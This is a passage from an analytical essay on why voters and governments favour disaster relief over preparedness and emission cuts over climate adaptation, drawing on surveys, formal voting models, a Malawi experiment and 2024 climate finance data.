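If most voters want preparedness, politicians may not know it. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the American public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. Telling people about past disaster losses increased their support, so advocates need not rely on forecasts of future losses.

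The legislators, however, typically think that the public cares more about relief, and they are more willing to spend on it, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief on the study. They also told Anderson and colleagues that they respond less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. So a legislator who learned that voters care about both might still act mainly on relief.

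Gilens and colleagues report that Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas found something similar in Canada in 2023. Local politicians who thought voters look beyond the short term supported long-term investment more. The direction of causation is unclear, since a politician who already likes long-term projects may also prefer to believe that voters do.

The American legislators may not be making a mistake. They are wrong about what people say they want, but if they are guessing what will win votes, Healy and Malhotra's results suggest they are about right.

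### Fitting the findings together

Gilens and colleagues think that voters would reward preparedness if they heard about it. Reporters cover the relief that follows a hurricane, but few cover a culvert replacement. Respondents in the candidate experiment knew what the governor had spent because the researchers told them, while voters in Healy and Malhotra's counties mostly had nobody to tell them. Project Impact fits this account, and so does a 2022 experiment by Mullin and Hansen. They told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding, and those officials became more willing to support a repair that required a substantial tax increase.

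Voters may not reward governments for preparedness even when they know about it. Wehde and Nowlin, in *Public Attribution of Responsibility for Disaster Preparedness across Three Levels of Government*, surveyed people on the southern Atlantic and Gulf coasts and found that they assign governments only limited responsibility for hurricane preparedness. Voters who think preparing is their own job may not credit a president for helping.

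Another possibility is that survey respondents support spending they wouldn't vote to pay for. Anderson and colleagues' respondents thought, on average, that their states should spend about six times as much as they did on preparedness, and also about six times as much on relief. Few of them would vote for the taxes this implies, and multiplying both by six would leave the balance between them unchanged. The referendums are a reason not to dismiss the surveys altogether, since those voters committed real money, but they were voting on a single plan.

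A third explanation is that people may understand and sincerely favour preparedness but not vote on it. In a presidential election they have one vote with which to weigh the economy, wars, abortion and the candidates' characters, so a mild preference for better drainage won't change many votes. A relief cheque might change the vote of a family that has lost its roof. Party loyalty also affects how people judge the government's record. Change Research's July 2026 poll, *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community*, found that 63% of Republicans but only 11% of Democrats had confidence in federal disaster preparedness. With opinions this partisan, it would be hard to win anybody over with a better flood plan.

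Legislators' mistaken beliefs can't reconcile the findings alone. They could explain why governments spend so little on preparedness, but Healy and Malhotra compared counties that received more of this money with counties that received less, and the extra money won no votes. The beliefs could still matter indirectly. Politicians who think nobody cares about preparedness won't bother to advertise it, so voters don't find out, and the next election appears to confirm the politicians' belief.

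The most plausible explanation, which combines the first and third accounts, is that voters seldom hear about preparedness, and when they do, most don't feel strongly enough about it to change their vote. How much each factor contributes is unknown, and it matters for the claim that visibility is the cause. Making preparedness more visible should win votes and eventually money if voters mainly lack information, but it would achieve much less if they mainly lack strong feelings about it.

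Someone could find out by repeating Healy and Malhotra's analysis with a measure of how much local news covered each project. Repeating it in another country would also help, because their result comes from five elections in one country, the last in 2004. Most later work on votes has looked at only half of the question. For example, Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that incumbents in Germany can win large and lasting gains from timely relief. But as Gilens and colleagues point out, that study didn't measure preparedness spending.

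Even good news coverage would not recreate the conditions of the candidate experiment, where respondents were told about the governor's spending as fact. Real voters would hear about it from the governor, who wants their votes, and from an opponent who calls it waste. In a year without floods, they would have little way to tell who was right.

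## Why would sensible voters favour measures they can see?

Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded relief and ignored preparedness, and called them myopic. But voters could behave this way without being shortsighted. Someone who can't tell whether a flood wall is sound, or whether the town needed it, has little reason to reward the politician who built it. Three formal models describe how a voter who reasons correctly would act under this kind of ignorance. If the models are right, telling people that preparedness pays on average may not change many votes, because their doubts are about a particular politician or project.

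### Judging a government by its results

Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, describe an incumbent who provides two public goods and wants to stay in office with as little effort as possible. The voters want whichever is abler, the incumbent or a challenger. Nobody knows how able the incumbent is, not even the incumbent. For each good,

result = ability + effort + luck

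"Effort" covers money as well as work. Voters see the two results but not the effort behind them, so they have to guess how much of a good result came from ability.

Voters can guess a government's competence better from some goods than from others, and the formal definition of visibility rests on this difference. A good is less visible when it is "harder to assess government competence, based on observed outcomes". In the model, luck varies more for less visible goods. Some results are hard to observe, such as deaths from malnutrition, which happen one at a time in many different places. Other results are easy to observe but depend on much besides the government. Parents and teachers affect literacy rates, for example, so voters learn little about the government from them.

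Voters have trouble judging a government by flood damage, as they do by literacy. The cost of a hurricane is public, but it depends mostly on where the storm came ashore and how strong it was. Whether a relief cheque arrived depends much less on chance.

Voters start with an estimate of the average politician's ability and adjust it when they see the results. They weight each result by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of the luck:

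estimated ability = [*h*₀ × average ability + *h*ₐ × (result A − expected effort on A) + *h*ᵦ × (result B − expected effort on B)] ÷ (*h*₀ + *h*ₐ + *h*ᵦ)

Here *h*ₐ and *h*ᵦ are the precisions of the two results, and *h*₀ is the precision of the starting estimate. One more unit of effort on good A raises the voters' estimate by *h*ₐ ÷ (*h*₀ + *h*ₐ + *h*ᵦ). For good B the gain is *h*ᵦ divided by the same sum. The incumbent's chance of re-election rises in proportion to the estimate, so the incumbent adds effort to each good until a little more would cost as much as the improved chance is worth. Dividing the condition for A by the condition for B cancels everything they share:

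marginal cost of effort on A ÷ marginal cost of effort on B = *h*ₐ ÷ *h*ᵦ

This equation does not include the value voters place on the goods. A planner who cared only about voters' welfare would set the same ratio of marginal costs equal to λ ÷ (1 − λ), where λ is the weight voters give to good A and 1 − λ is the weight they give to good B.

#### A worked example

Suppose luck has a variance of 1 for good A and 4 for good B, so the precisions are 1 and 0.25. Voters care four times as much about good B, so λ is 0.2. Each good has a separate cost that rises with the square of the effort put into it, so its marginal cost is proportional to that effort.

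The planner's ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, so the planner divides effort between A and B in the proportion 1 to 4. The incumbent's ratio is 1 ÷ 0.25, so the incumbent divides it 4 to 1. If each has one unit of effort, the planner puts 0.2 into A and 0.8 into B, which gives voters a benefit of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68. The incumbent puts 0.8 into A and 0.2 into B, which gives voters 0.32, less than half the benefit for the same effort.

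Voters expect the incumbent to favour good A and subtract the expected effort before judging ability, so on average the extra effort does not improve the incumbent's reputation. But an incumbent who cut back on A would fall short of voters' expectations and look incompetent, so every incumbent keeps spending on it.

#### More democracy, and the case of famine

Mani and Mukand represent a country's degree of democracy as the probability that it holds an election. Without an election, the incumbent in their model makes no effort on either good. In the worked example, doubling the probability of an election might raise effort from 0.4 to 0.8 on the visible good and from 0.1 to 0.2 on the less visible one. Voters get more of both, but the gap in effort grows from 0.3 to 0.6. If the two goods compete for the same money or staff, the less visible one may gain nothing.

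The paper's main example is hunger in India. The economist Amartya Sen observed in 1982 that India had been remarkably successful at preventing famines since independence but had a bad record on everyday hunger. By one estimate the paper cites, famines killed 70 million people in the twentieth century, fewer than 100,000 of them in democracies. Chronic malnutrition kills far more people than famine, but Sen noted that newspapers seldom cover it.

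Famine prevention complicates the usual story about preparedness, because it also limits harm in advance. Voters don't see a famine that was prevented, but they would notice one that happened and know whom to blame, so politicians have good reason to prepare. By the same logic, a mayor would keep the storm drains clear if residents could tell whether blocked drains had caused a flood or the flood was too big for any drain to handle.

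The comparison illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, since famine and malnutrition also differ in what they cost to fix and how long it takes. About 80% of the famine deaths occurred in China and the Soviet Union, which differed from democracies in many ways besides elections. A 2002 study by Gauri and Khaleghian, cited by Mani and Mukand, offers somewhat better support. It found lower immunisation coverage in democracies than in autocracies, and voters can hardly see the benefits of vaccination. But autocracies can also compel people to accept vaccines, and their statistics face less scrutiny.

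#### When low expectations fulfil themselves

Highly democratic countries don't generally neglect health and education, as Mani and Mukand acknowledge. To account for this, they change the model so that an able government gets more out of each unit of effort. In the revised model, if voters expect little effort on the less visible good, they put a good result down to luck, so the incumbent gets no credit and does best to make little effort. If voters expect a lot of effort, they put the same result down to ability, so making an effort is worthwhile.

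Two places with similar institutions can therefore have very different outcomes. Mani and Mukand point to Sri Lanka, which has done better on health and education than India at a similar level of democracy, and to the state of Kerala, which has done better than richer parts of India. In this version of the model, a little more democracy widens the gap between the visible good and the neglected one while the latter stays neglected, but a lot more democracy eventually narrows it.

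The change makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because governments may now either neglect measures with low visibility or fund them adequately. It also doesn't fit easily with the American disaster figures, since the United States was already highly democratic when the federal government spent 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

The result depends on voters not seeing how the government divides its effort. Mani and Mukand defend this assumption for developing countries, where many voters can't read and published spending figures are unreliable. American budgets are public, so for the United States the assumption has to be that few people look at them.

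### Money that voters can't follow

In Bueno de Mesquita's counterterrorism model, voters can see airport checkpoints but not the infiltration of terrorist groups. They doubt the government's priorities rather than its ability, and they can't tell whether it spent money meant for infiltration on something it cares about more.

Suppose a dollar spent on checkpoints prevents $1 of harm, and a dollar spent on infiltration prevents $2. If voters expect the government to divert 60% of the infiltration budget, a dollar in that budget prevents only 40% of $2, or 80 cents. Checkpoints then prevent more harm per dollar budgeted, so even voters who know that infiltration works better should demand checkpoints. A $100 million budget spent on checkpoints prevents $100 million of harm, while an honest government could have prevented $200 million by spending it on infiltration.

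If a hidden programme is *k* times as effective as the visible one, voters should prefer the visible one when they expect the government to divert more than 1 − 1/*k* of the hidden programme's money. For a programme twice as effective, the threshold is 50%. A ratio of two is realistic for disasters, since Davlasheridze and colleagues put the return on long-term mitigation at almost twice the return on recovery. But for a programme 15 times as effective, the threshold is 93%, and few voters can be that cynical. Distrust can therefore reasonably explain why voters neglect measures that are moderately better than the visible alternative, but it is a poor explanation when the measures are vastly better.

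This example also shows why the distortion grows when the government cares less about terrorism than voters do. A government that shared voters' priorities would not want to divert the money, so voters could leave the choice to it.

But terrorists can see the checkpoints too, and can attack a railway station instead. The more tactics they have, the less any single defence achieves. If half of the harm that checkpoints prevent simply moves elsewhere, each dollar spent on them is worth 50 cents to society as a whole. The hidden infiltration programme would then be better value even if 60% of its budget went missing. But voters still can't check what the government spends on infiltration, so a promise to spend more on it is a weak basis for deciding whom to re-elect.

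Bueno de Mesquita cautions that his model assumes the measures voters can see are also the ones that work against only one tactic. Some measures don't fit this assumption. Undercover air marshals, for example, protect only aircraft, but passengers can't see them. The switching of tactics also requires an opponent who adapts. This part of the model therefore applies to criminals who write phishing emails but not to flood defences, because hurricanes don't adapt to defences.

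### When prevention itself looks suspicious

The third model, in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), assumes that voters can see spending on prevention but don't know politicians' motives. The voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for the public, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) explains why sensible voters distrust spending on prevention. They know what the politician spent on it, whether a disaster happened and what relief followed, but not how likely the disaster was or whether the politician is corrupt. A corrupt politician can profit from prevention contracts, and so will build a sea wall whether or not the town needs one. Voters therefore take spending on prevention as a sign of corruption.

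An example with invented numbers shows why a voter might draw this conclusion. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 mayors are honest, that 30% of towns need a sea wall, and that only the mayor knows whether the town needs one. Honest mayors build a wall only where it is needed, so 24 of them build one. All 20 corrupt mayors build one. Of the 44 mayors who build, 24 are honest, or 55%. A challenger picked at random has an 80% chance of being honest, so a voter thinking about the next term should replace a mayor who built a wall. The mayors who built nothing are all honest, so the voter should keep them.

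Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs then stop building, even in towns that need a wall. Corrupt mayors also have reason to hold back if they value the job more than the contract. Almost every mayor wins re-election, and the voters know that about 30 of every 100 towns lack a wall they need.

The penalty shrinks as the need becomes more obvious. If 90% of towns needed a wall, 72 of the 92 builders (78%) would be honest, so a builder would be almost as likely to be honest as the challenger. The model should therefore apply best to rare hazards that only officials and engineers can assess, and worst to places that flood every year.

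It also requires that politicians can steal more easily from prevention than from relief. *Climate Games* (2024), by the political scientists Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline, defends this assumption by arguing that a mayor's friend might get the contract to rebuild flooded houses, but everyone can see that the houses need rebuilding. Evidence from Malawi suggests otherwise. Local officials told a researcher that politicians use humanitarian aid to buy votes, and Hartmann notes that members of parliament can apply to disaster response funds and are rarely turned down.

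### Do people distrust spending on prevention?

Each model implies things that researchers can look for:

| Model | What voters are unsure about | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mani and Mukand | How able the government is | Voters reward effort as such, not just as a sign of ability |
| Bueno de Mesquita | Where unseen money goes | Voters don't care whether a leader can profit |
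| Gailmard and Patty | Why the politician wants to spend | Voters reward extra prevention even when they can't tell whether it is needed |

Andrews, Delton and Kline tested whether people notice that a leader could profit. In their game, four citizens face an imaginary flood that will wipe out their real money. Each has 135 tokens and decides how many to put towards a levee. The levee costs 80, 160, 240, 320 or 400 tokens, and only a fifth player, the leader, knows which. The leader tells the citizens a cost, which need not be true. If the citizens contribute enough, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, everybody loses everything. Online players could win up to $1.35, and students in a laboratory up to $27.

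In one version of the game, the leader gains nothing by lying, while in the other, the leader keeps a quarter of whatever citizens contribute beyond the true cost. In the second version, a citizen who reasons carefully should disbelieve a leader who names either of the two highest figures, and contribute as if the levee cost 240 tokens. The citizen should believe lower figures, because a leader gains nothing by understating the cost.

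When leaders claimed that the levee cost 400 tokens, 32% of citizens believed those who couldn't profit and 20% believed those who could. Citizens were also less likely to contribute their share at the two highest claimed costs if the leader could profit. *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), the journal article on the experiment, presents this as a reason why voters might oppose spending on disaster prevention.

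But two-thirds of the citizens disbelieved the 400-token claim even when the leader had no reason to lie, so most of the distrust had nothing to do with the leader's incentives. Some players may not have understood the game, and others may distrust anyone who asks for the maximum. Bueno de Mesquita, like Gailmard and Patty, assumes that people pay attention to what leaders could gain, and the game supports that assumption. It has no election or relief spending, though, so it can't show that this attention leads people to prefer relief.

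There are some examples from politics outside the laboratory. In UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, Andrews describes a mayor in Oklahoma who asked for disaster prevention money with few details, promised that a task force would work out the rest, and embezzled about $4 million. *Climate Games* compares two carbon taxes proposed in Washington State. Initiative 732 would have returned the revenue through cuts in other taxes, while Initiative 1631 would have let legislators decide which environmental projects to fund. Voters rejected Initiative 732 in 2016, so limiting legislators' discretion wasn't enough to win them over. They rejected Initiative 1631 in 2018 by a slightly narrower margin, partly because of the discretion it gave legislators.

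Gilens and colleagues' survey of Americans gives little support to corruption as an explanation. Respondents rated reasons for putting relief first, including the risk that officials would misuse prevention money. On average, they rated this risk between a "fair" and a "good" reason, below several other arguments for relief. Support for preparedness was higher among people who think well of the government, which is the pattern that distrust would produce. But distrust seems to reduce enthusiasm for preparedness without reversing people's preference.

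This is stronger evidence against general cynicism about prevention than against Gailmard and Patty's model. A voter can believe that prevention is usually good value and still wonder why a particular mayor wants to build a particular wall. The survey by Gilens and colleagues challenges the model more directly, because its hypothetical governors gained support by spending more on preparedness, while the model predicts that they would lose it. But the model's voters are suspicious because they don't know whether the spending is needed, and the survey gave its respondents arguments that largely settled that question.

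### What voters reward in Malawi

Hartmann ran an experiment that separates what a politician did from what came of it. In November 2018, his interviewers visited 810 people in 36 villages in southern Malawi, in a river basin that floods almost every year. Each person chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament. The candidates were men of the same age and tribe who differed at random on seven points. This table gives the effect of each point on a candidate's chance of being chosen:

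| The candidate ... | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worked hard on a disaster preparedness plan | +5 |
| Attended meetings to coordinate relief | +9 |
| Had a preparedness plan that limited the flood damage | +11 |
| Donated funds to the village | +12 |
| Asked foreign donors for help | +12 |
| Visited the disaster site and talked to victims | +16 |
| Had a conviction for embezzling aid | −24 |
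| Had a conviction for buying votes | −17 |

Voters rewarded work on relief more than work on preparedness, but they rewarded a successful preparedness plan about as much as a donation. Hartmann concludes that voters value preparedness when it works but doubt that it will. Respondents who happened to see several candidates whose preparedness work had succeeded gave more credit for such work. He calls this evidence suggestive, and he formed the hypothesis about effectiveness only after preregistering the study.

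Pessimism is a doubtful explanation of the gap, though. Every description stated whether the preparedness plan had limited the damage, so respondents didn't need to guess. If they still gave less credit for working on a plan than for attending relief meetings, they may prefer politicians who turn up after a flood. A donation is also an odd measure of successful relief, because it is a gift to the village that a politician can make without organising relief well.

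The results also don't match Mani and Mukand's account of what voters want. If two candidates achieve the same outcome, a voter who cares only about ability should prefer the one who needed less effort. The villagers preferred the one who worked harder, perhaps because they expected him to keep working hard after the election, which the politicians in the model never do.

The candidate's visit to the disaster site earned the largest reward, although a visit repairs no damage. A bias towards what people can see does not explain this, because the interviewers described visits and preparedness plans equally clearly. The villagers must have liked the visit for some other reason, such as the sympathy it expressed. If voters elsewhere feel the same way, politicians would still get some credit for visible responses to a disaster even if voters were fully informed about preparedness.

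Hartmann also tested whether suspicion of corruption explains why voters reward preparedness work so little. If it did, that work should have counted for more when the candidate had a clean record, but the record made no detectable difference to how much it counted. This is evidence against distrust as the explanation for the gap in Malawi. It is a weaker test of Gailmard and Patty's model, because the interviewers told people whether each candidate was corrupt and everyone in the area knows that floods will come, while voters in the model know neither.

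### Elections and the timing of spending

If visible results win votes, we would expect governments to shift money towards them as an election approaches. The direct evidence on disasters is thin. Hartmann cites a 2022 study by Alicia Cooperman, which found that Brazilian mayors issue drought declarations, which trigger relief payments, in the run-up to elections. This suggests that they think relief wins votes. But like Healy and Malhotra's county data, the study can't separate the effect of visibility from that of private benefit. That would require tracking spending over the electoral cycle on two equally useful kinds of public works, one easier for voters to judge than the other.

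Hartmann cites another Brazilian study, by Francisco Cavalcanti in 2018, of how people voted after droughts. Voters rewarded the president's party for both relief and preparedness, though the effect of relief was larger and more robust. In the American result, by contrast, voters did not reward preparedness. Mani and Mukand's model could explain why Brazilian voters gave some credit for preparedness, because a drought lets people see whether the preparations worked. The model does not as easily explain why they still rewarded relief more.

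All three models also assume that politicians act mainly to stay in office. Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that governments can and do prepare for natural hazards when ruling elites have a motive and the state can carry out the work. The models almost entirely leave out the state's capacity. In a country where the government can hand out food but can't reliably build a dam, voters who prefer the food may have judged their government correctly, and better information about its spending wouldn't change their minds.

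## Why does cutting emissions attract more money than adapting to climate change?

Simple economic theory predicts that governments will spend too little on cutting emissions but not on adaptation. Suppose a country could pay $50 to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide that would do $200 of damage around the world. If 5% of that damage would fall on the country itself, it gains only $10 from the cut and is better off leaving it to others, which economists call *free-riding*. If it instead spends the $50 on drains that save its own citizens $200 of flood damage, it keeps the whole benefit. *Climate finance for adaptation*, from the French development research foundation FERDI, also distinguishes adaptation, which targets local impacts, from emission cuts, which have a global objective.

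Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026) counted $1,907 billion spent on cutting emissions in 2024 and $64 billion on adaptation, a ratio of about 30 to 1. Another $36 billion served both purposes. These figures come from *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, a report by the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, and include public and private money spent at home or abroad.

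### Who provides the money

The ratio depends heavily on who is paying:

| Source of the money, 2024 | Emission cuts | Adaptation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investors and households | $1,232 billion | $3.8 billion | 320 to 1 |
| Public bodies, spending at home | $541 billion | $19 billion | 28 to 1 |
| Public bodies, spending abroad | $134 billion | $41 billion | 3 to 1 |

Private money makes up two-thirds of the gap between funding for cutting emissions and funding for adaptation. A bank that lends to a solar farm doesn't care whether voters can judge the government by it, so visibility could affect this part of the gap only indirectly, through the policies that make solar farms profitable.

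Much of the public money spent at home doesn't come from elected governments' budgets either. State-owned banks and companies provided $329 billion of climate finance in 2024, and China accounted for 72% of that. Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections, so models of voters and incumbents can't explain why they favour solar panels over flood defences.

The climate money that rich countries raise for poorer ones is the best place to look for a bias among elected governments. The OECD counted $136.7 billion of it in 2024, including some private investment that public money attracted. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reports that $86.9 billion went to emission cuts and $15.1 billion to projects that serve both aims, which leaves about $35 billion, or a quarter, for adaptation. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, rich countries agreed to aim for a balance between emission cuts and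 adaptation.

### How large is the need?

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (Watkiss, Butera and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developing countries will need $310 billion to $365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. They received $26 billion in international public finance for adaptation in 2023, down from $28 billion in 2022. The estimated need is 12 to 14 times the 2023 amount.

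Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* (2025) describes the different methods behind the two ends of the range. The $310 billion figure is a modelled estimate of what adaptation would cost in each sector and country if global emissions followed a middling path. For the $365 billion figure, researchers added up the funding that governments requested in 97 national climate plans and extrapolated it to all 155 developing countries.

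Governments write these plans partly to attract donors, so they have a reason to ask for a lot. A country with few staff may also leave out some of its needs. The model avoids these problems, but someone still has to decide how much protection each country should have. Neither method estimates what the next dollar would achieve. Spending on emission cuts also falls short. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the world needs to spend $7.8 trillion a year on them between 2025 and 2030, about four times what it spends now.

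UNEP's 2026 edition, *Ready? Not*, lowers the estimate slightly, to $305 billion a year by 2035. According to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026), that estimate leaves out what private firms need for their own adaptation, which could double the figure. Public finance from abroad was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, only about $1 billion more than in 2023. That implies a higher 2023 figure than the $26 billion in the previous edition, so comparing figures across the two editions would exaggerate the growth.

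### What governments have promised

In 2021, governments agreed that rich countries should double their 2019 adaptation finance to about $40 billion a year by 2025. UNEP warned in its 2025 Adaptation Gap Report that they were on course to miss this target. The outlook in the 2026 report is better because development banks probably lent much more in 2025, but official figures aren't out yet.

At COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, governments called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. An earlier proposal had set the date at 2030, and the final text gives no baseline, as MACC Hub's *COP30 outcome* points out. UNEP projects that tripling would bring in $85 billion to $120 billion a year. The need in 2035 is $305 billion in today's money, or more than $400 billion with 3% annual inflation, so tripling would cover only 20% to 29% of it.

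COP31, which ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, did not make the promise firmer. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that countries left a proposed $120 billion adaptation target undecided and failed to adopt the conference's main political text, the Antalya Pact. The dispute over the pact was mostly about controlling emissions at the source. The European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it, and the EU objected that it failed to acknowledge the role of fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and say many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak wording on tripling adaptation finance.

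The pact also included provisions to increase adaptation finance, so in this case a fight over fossil fuels did hold up a text on adaptation. But the wording on finance was vague, which Chatterjee and Kung themselves call a significant shortcoming, so the delay probably cost adaptation little money.

Countries did adopt several smaller decisions. One moves the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, fully under the Paris Agreement, with a 17-member board on which developing countries keep a majority (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

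### What the totals leave out

UNEP calculates the adaptation finance gap by comparing the full cost of adaptation in developing countries with only the public finance they receive from abroad. The gap therefore leaves out what these countries and their citizens spend themselves. Free-riding theory predicts that they would provide most of the money for adaptation, because they get the benefit.

The Climate Policy Initiative tries to count domestic public spending on adaptation, but its accounts for 2024 include only $19 billion. National development banks supplied $11.4 billion of this, and 87% of their share came from the China Development Bank. Green bonds, which governments and others sell to pay for environmental projects, supplied $6.6 billion. That leaves about $1 billion for all other domestic public spending on adaptation worldwide. American public spending on adaptation is $15 billion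 a year or more, by the earlier estimate of 0.05% of GDP, so the accounts must leave out almost all ordinary budgets for drains and sea walls.

The counting rules also favour emission cuts. According to Abraham and colleagues, public funders usually count the full cost of a project that cuts emissions, but only the part of a project's cost that goes to adaptation. A $100 million solar farm counts as $100 million spent on cutting emissions. If a government builds a $100 million road and spends $5 million of that on raising it above flood level, only the $5 million counts as adaptation.

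Climate finance accounts also undercount private spending on adaptation. They include the $111 billion that households spent on electric cars in 2024, which is more than all recorded adaptation finance, but hardly any of what people spend on cooling their homes or storm-proofing their roofs. They also exclude insurance, another form of adaptation.

Many funders record money that protects people from the climate as development aid or maintenance. Adaptation is harder to label than emissions cuts because it depends on local conditions. A solar panel cuts emissions anywhere, but a desalination plant counts as adaptation only if climate change is making water scarce there. In a region with plenty of water, the same plant only meets growing demand, so someone has to judge each case.

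Nobody knows how much adaptation spending these gaps leave out. Actual spending would have to be 30 times the recorded figure to match spending on emission cuts, which seems unlikely. But if it were five times the recorded figure, the ratio would fall from 30 to 1 to about 6 to 1, so the recorded ratio is poor evidence of how governments divide their money.

### Solar farms have paying customers

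A solar farm sells electricity, so its owner can borrow against future sales, and the lender can calculate the risk. A flood wall protects thousands of people who pay nothing for it, so a private investor has no way to earn the money back. Abraham and colleagues list poorly defined revenue, widely spread benefits, high perceived risk and small project size as the main barriers to private investment in adaptation.

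We can test this explanation by comparing emission cuts that earn revenue with those that don't. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that by 2030 the energy sector could cut emissions by 12.2 billion tonnes, and farming, forestry and other land use by 8 billion. Energy received $952 billion in 2024, or about $78 for each tonne it could cut, while land use received $8 billion, or about $1 a tonne. Protecting a forest and building a wind farm both control emissions at the source, but few people will pay a forest's owner to protect it.

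The huge funding advantage of emission cuts disappears in sectors where neither they nor adaptation projects earn much. In farming and land use, adaptation received about $5.5 billion in the same year, compared with $8 billion for emission cuts. In water supply and sewage, where weak revenues put off private investors, emission cuts received $15 billion of the $45 billion total. The other $30 billion or so went to adaptation and to projects that serve both aims.

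Private investors fund adaptation when they can charge for it. Water projects received $2.9 billion of the $3.8 billion of private adaptation finance in 2024, and most of the private money in that sector goes to desalination plants, which sell water.

Abraham and colleagues argue that investors wrongly assume adaptation can't pay. A Climate Policy Initiative programme has developed about 20 ways of financing adaptation over the last decade, and these have attracted more than $650 million of private money, about the price of one large desalination plant. UNEP thinks the private sector could realistically provide $50 billion a year by 2035, up from about $5 billion now, but warns that many of the schemes would pass most of the cost back to developing countries or households.

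Revenue doesn't fully explain the gap, because governments helped to create that revenue. The cost of solar electricity fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and Abraham and colleagues credit early public support with making renewable energy competitive. Visibility may have been one reason governments subsidised solar panels years before they were profitable, but energy security may have been another, since countries wanted to import less oil and gas.

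Public money also still goes to projects that private investors would fund. About 80% of public spending on emission cuts in the energy sector in 2024 went to wind and solar power. If private investors would have built many of those projects anyway, the public money achieved little, and moving some of it to flood defences would probably do more good. This is the best argument in the finance data that governments underfund adaptation at the margin. But nobody has measured how many projects would have gone ahead without public money, and the same argument would support moving the money to forests or electricity grids.

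### What donors get back

The incentive to free-ride changes when one country pays for projects in another. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so in the example above, the country gains $10 whether it pays to avoid a tonne at home or in India. If it pays for drains in Bangladesh, Bangladeshis get the $200 and the donor gets only goodwill. A purely self-interested donor would therefore fund the cut in India, if it funded either.

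This reasoning could explain some of the tilt in foreign aid, but it doesn't fit the overall pattern well. The donor's share of the benefit should matter most for spending abroad, yet that spending has the smallest tilt in the table, at 3 to 1. Donors evidently have other motives, such as responsibility for past emissions or the promise of balance in the Paris Agreement. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether donors that expect more damage from climate change spend a larger share of their aid on emission cuts.

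Projects that cut emissions probably also attract more money because they can more easily repay loans. Most international public finance for emission cuts is lent to particular projects, and a power plant can repay a loan from its sales, while a village that builds a storm shelter has no sales from it to repay one. In 2023, 70% of international adaptation finance consisted of grants or cheap loans, which cost a donor more than lending at market rates. Grants have since become harder to obtain, as foreign aid fell by 23% in 2025, the steepest fall on record.

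### Tonnes, and nothing like them

Emission cuts have a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, so a government can set a target and anyone can compare a wind farm in Denmark with a new boiler in Peru. Adaptation has no such unit, because a sea wall protects houses while a heat warning saves lives, and the value of each depends on the place.

Counting tonnes of emissions shows how much a project reduces the hazard, but not how much harm it avoids, which is as hard to estimate for emission cuts as for sea walls. Economists can compare adaptation projects by putting a monetary value on lives and houses, as American researchers have done for disaster grants. But adaptation lacks a measure that governments agree on and can collect cheaply.

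Governments have been trying to agree on how to measure adaptation. The Paris Agreement set a "global goal on adaptation" but did not define how to tell whether countries were meeting it. Experts spent two years drawing up indicators, and COP30 adopted a list of 59. According to the French think tank IDDRI, governments renegotiated some of them in the last hours of the conference. MACC Hub adds that the technical work became tied up with the dispute over finance. This is understandable, because an indicator that shows countries falling behind strengthens their claim to more finance, and one that requires data they don't have adds to their costs.

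At the final session, Panama, Uruguay and several other countries protested that the chair had gavelled the decision through while their delegates were signalling objections, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). They also complained that the final list erased two years of expert work.

The adopted indicators can't be added together. OECD's *What was agreed in Belém and why does it matter?* (2026) describes some as yes-or-no questions, some as quantities and some as reports of status. *Next Steps for the Belem Adaptation Indicators* (2026), from the American climate policy organisation C2ES, notes that the supporting definitions and reporting methods are partly missing.

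A year later in Antalya, countries approved a technical task force to fill these gaps. Under the UNFCCC's *Draft text on CMA agenda item 9(a)* (2026), a negotiating draft from three days before the conference ended, the task force would write a factsheet and a method for each of the 59 indicators by November 2027 and identify those for which no method exists. The results would be "technical, voluntary and non-prescriptive". The draft also contains three alternative proposals for choosing the members.

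Without an agreed measure, neither a donor nor a voter can easily tell whether last year's adaptation money achieved anything. In Mani and Mukand's terms, that makes adaptation a less visible good. UNEP's 2025 analysis of what countries told the UN about adaptation found that only 15% of the entries concerned actions and 7% concerned results, while most of the rest described hazards, impacts and priorities. A plan is easy to announce and count whether or not it achieves anything, and 172 of 197 countries have an adaptation plan or policy, though 36 of these are out of date.

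Having a unit of measurement isn't enough to attract money, though. Emissions cuts from forests and farmland can be counted in tonnes, but funding for them was about $1 for each tonne that could be cut. Those tonnes are harder to measure than a power station's, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that adaptation's lack of revenue matters more than its lack of a unit.

### Voters can punish control at the source

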